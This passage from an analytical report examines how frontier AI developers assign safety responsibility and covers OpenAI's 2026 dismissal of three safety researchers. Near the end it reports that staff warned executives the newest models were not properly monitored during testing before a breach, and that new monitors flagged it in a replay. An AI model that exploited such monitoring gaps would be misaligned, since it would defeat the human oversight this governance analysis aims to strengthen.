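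Schuett argued for the third group in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). An internal audit team would be independent of senior management. It could tell the board when a company's risk practices were failing, and employees could take their concerns to it. This might help at OpenAI, where the board's Safety and Security Committee is part-time and gets most of its information from company staff. Schuett acknowledged that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors are skilled enough to recognise a bad practice. OpenAI's closest equivalent to an internal audit team is its November pilot with outside assessors.

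### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind assign the responsibility

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company follows the policy. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took the job in October 2024. Under the version then in force, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. The officer also received reports of possible violations. Anthropic appears to have kept the post when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

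This is clearer than OpenAI's arrangement, because outsiders know whom to ask. But it isn't independent in the sense the Basel Committee meant, because Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer and so has a large part in building the models whose risks he judges. As head of Preparedness, Scandinaro had less power than Kaplan but fewer conflicting duties.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the Frontier Safety Framework it had in place at the start of 2026, dated September 2025, a governance body must find a model's safety case adequate before general release if the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025) describes an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. That council worked with a Responsibility and Safety Council chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating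 officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility.

A committee can consider different risks together, and including an operating executive brings in someone from outside research. But a committee is harder to hold responsible than an officer, and Legg's position raises the same question as Kaplan's. None of the three companies has given the final decision to someone independent of both research and sales. The industry therefore had no norm of independent risk teams for OpenAI to depart from when it made its July 2026 change.

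### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October they published their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and gave their own accounts on social media.

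| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked |

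Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety, presumably Jain, told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Wang's account is the most detailed. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without a label, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one and reported it to the executive within minutes.

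OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI still did not describe the violations. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

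Later reports added detail to OpenAI's side. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

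A company with valuable secrets has good reason to worry about this. The Information had published an article on 1 September about the technique behind Astra, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. An employer cannot check what an employee sent once the messages have disappeared.

But they also don't prove that anyone sent anything confidential, since plenty of people use them routinely. The three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and deny being The Information's source. They also argue that the article harmed their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits to models that humans can't monitor. Redwood had examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack with METR, which easily explains some contact with its staff, but not necessarily these chats.

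### The disagreement over METR

OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about METR's part in this. Forlini reported that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it involved that work. OpenAI may have objected to particular information Korbak sent rather than to his talking to METR at all. METR declined to comment to NPR.

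Much depends on what the rules were at the time. OpenAI calls them clear, but the three maintain that it was still working them out during the investigation. They also asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, but if it agrees with this one, its rules on such work can't have been as clear as it says. It could support its case by publishing the dated policy that applied during the investigation.

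The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but so far it has not done so, and METR is one of the four organisations in the pilot that OpenAI announced in November. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired Korbak to get rid of outside scrutiny, though the company was also under heavy public pressure to keep its promise on outside assessors.

Campaigners and legislators mostly took the researchers' side. On 1 October, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for slower development with the firing of "the very people hired to keep us safe". Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued on 12 October in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals showed the danger of letting the industry regulate itself. Both reacted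 before anyone outside OpenAI could judge the alleged violations.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats responded more usefully on 29 October by asking for the facts. In 11 sets of questions, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered that a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

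### Can embedded staff object?

The dismissals are weaker evidence on this question than they first appear. The three people dismissed report reasons involving outside contacts and an email account, and none has said that OpenAI fired them for opposing a particular release or giving a model a high risk rating. Nor is any of them known to have been one of the research leaders OpenAI mentioned in August. A biology leader who asks for three more weeks of testing is in a different position from a researcher who messages someone at another organisation.

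The dismissals could still make objections less likely. Employees deciding whether to speak up don't know what OpenAI's investigators found. They know only that three safety colleagues lost their jobs suddenly, that two of them had investigated the company's worst incident, and that OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, not explaining them could discourage people who have done nothing wrong from objecting. The three say this is already happening, but their claim is hard to confirm because the best witnesses are their former colleagues, who would be afraid to talk if it is true.

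California's whistleblower protections may not help much here, because SB 53 does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

A separate team would not automatically have protected the three, because the head of safety could presumably have dismissed members of a Preparedness team just as easily. Bank rules give the board a say in removing the chief risk officer, but not normally in removing junior staff. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett proposed could at least have reviewed the evidence and reported to the board before the dismissals, if the board had given it that job.

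An episode from before the July 2026 change is a better test of whether staff can object. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Constantin reports that the executives said the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar's earlier letter did not mention the warnings.

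The two employees could object, and OpenAI is not known to have punished them. But their objection had no effect, even though OpenAI still had a Preparedness team and, if the warnings came after February, a full-time head for it. At the end of October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The executives who turned down the request for better monitoring were also responsible for releasing the models on time, which is the conflict of interest the Columbia board wanted NASA to remove.
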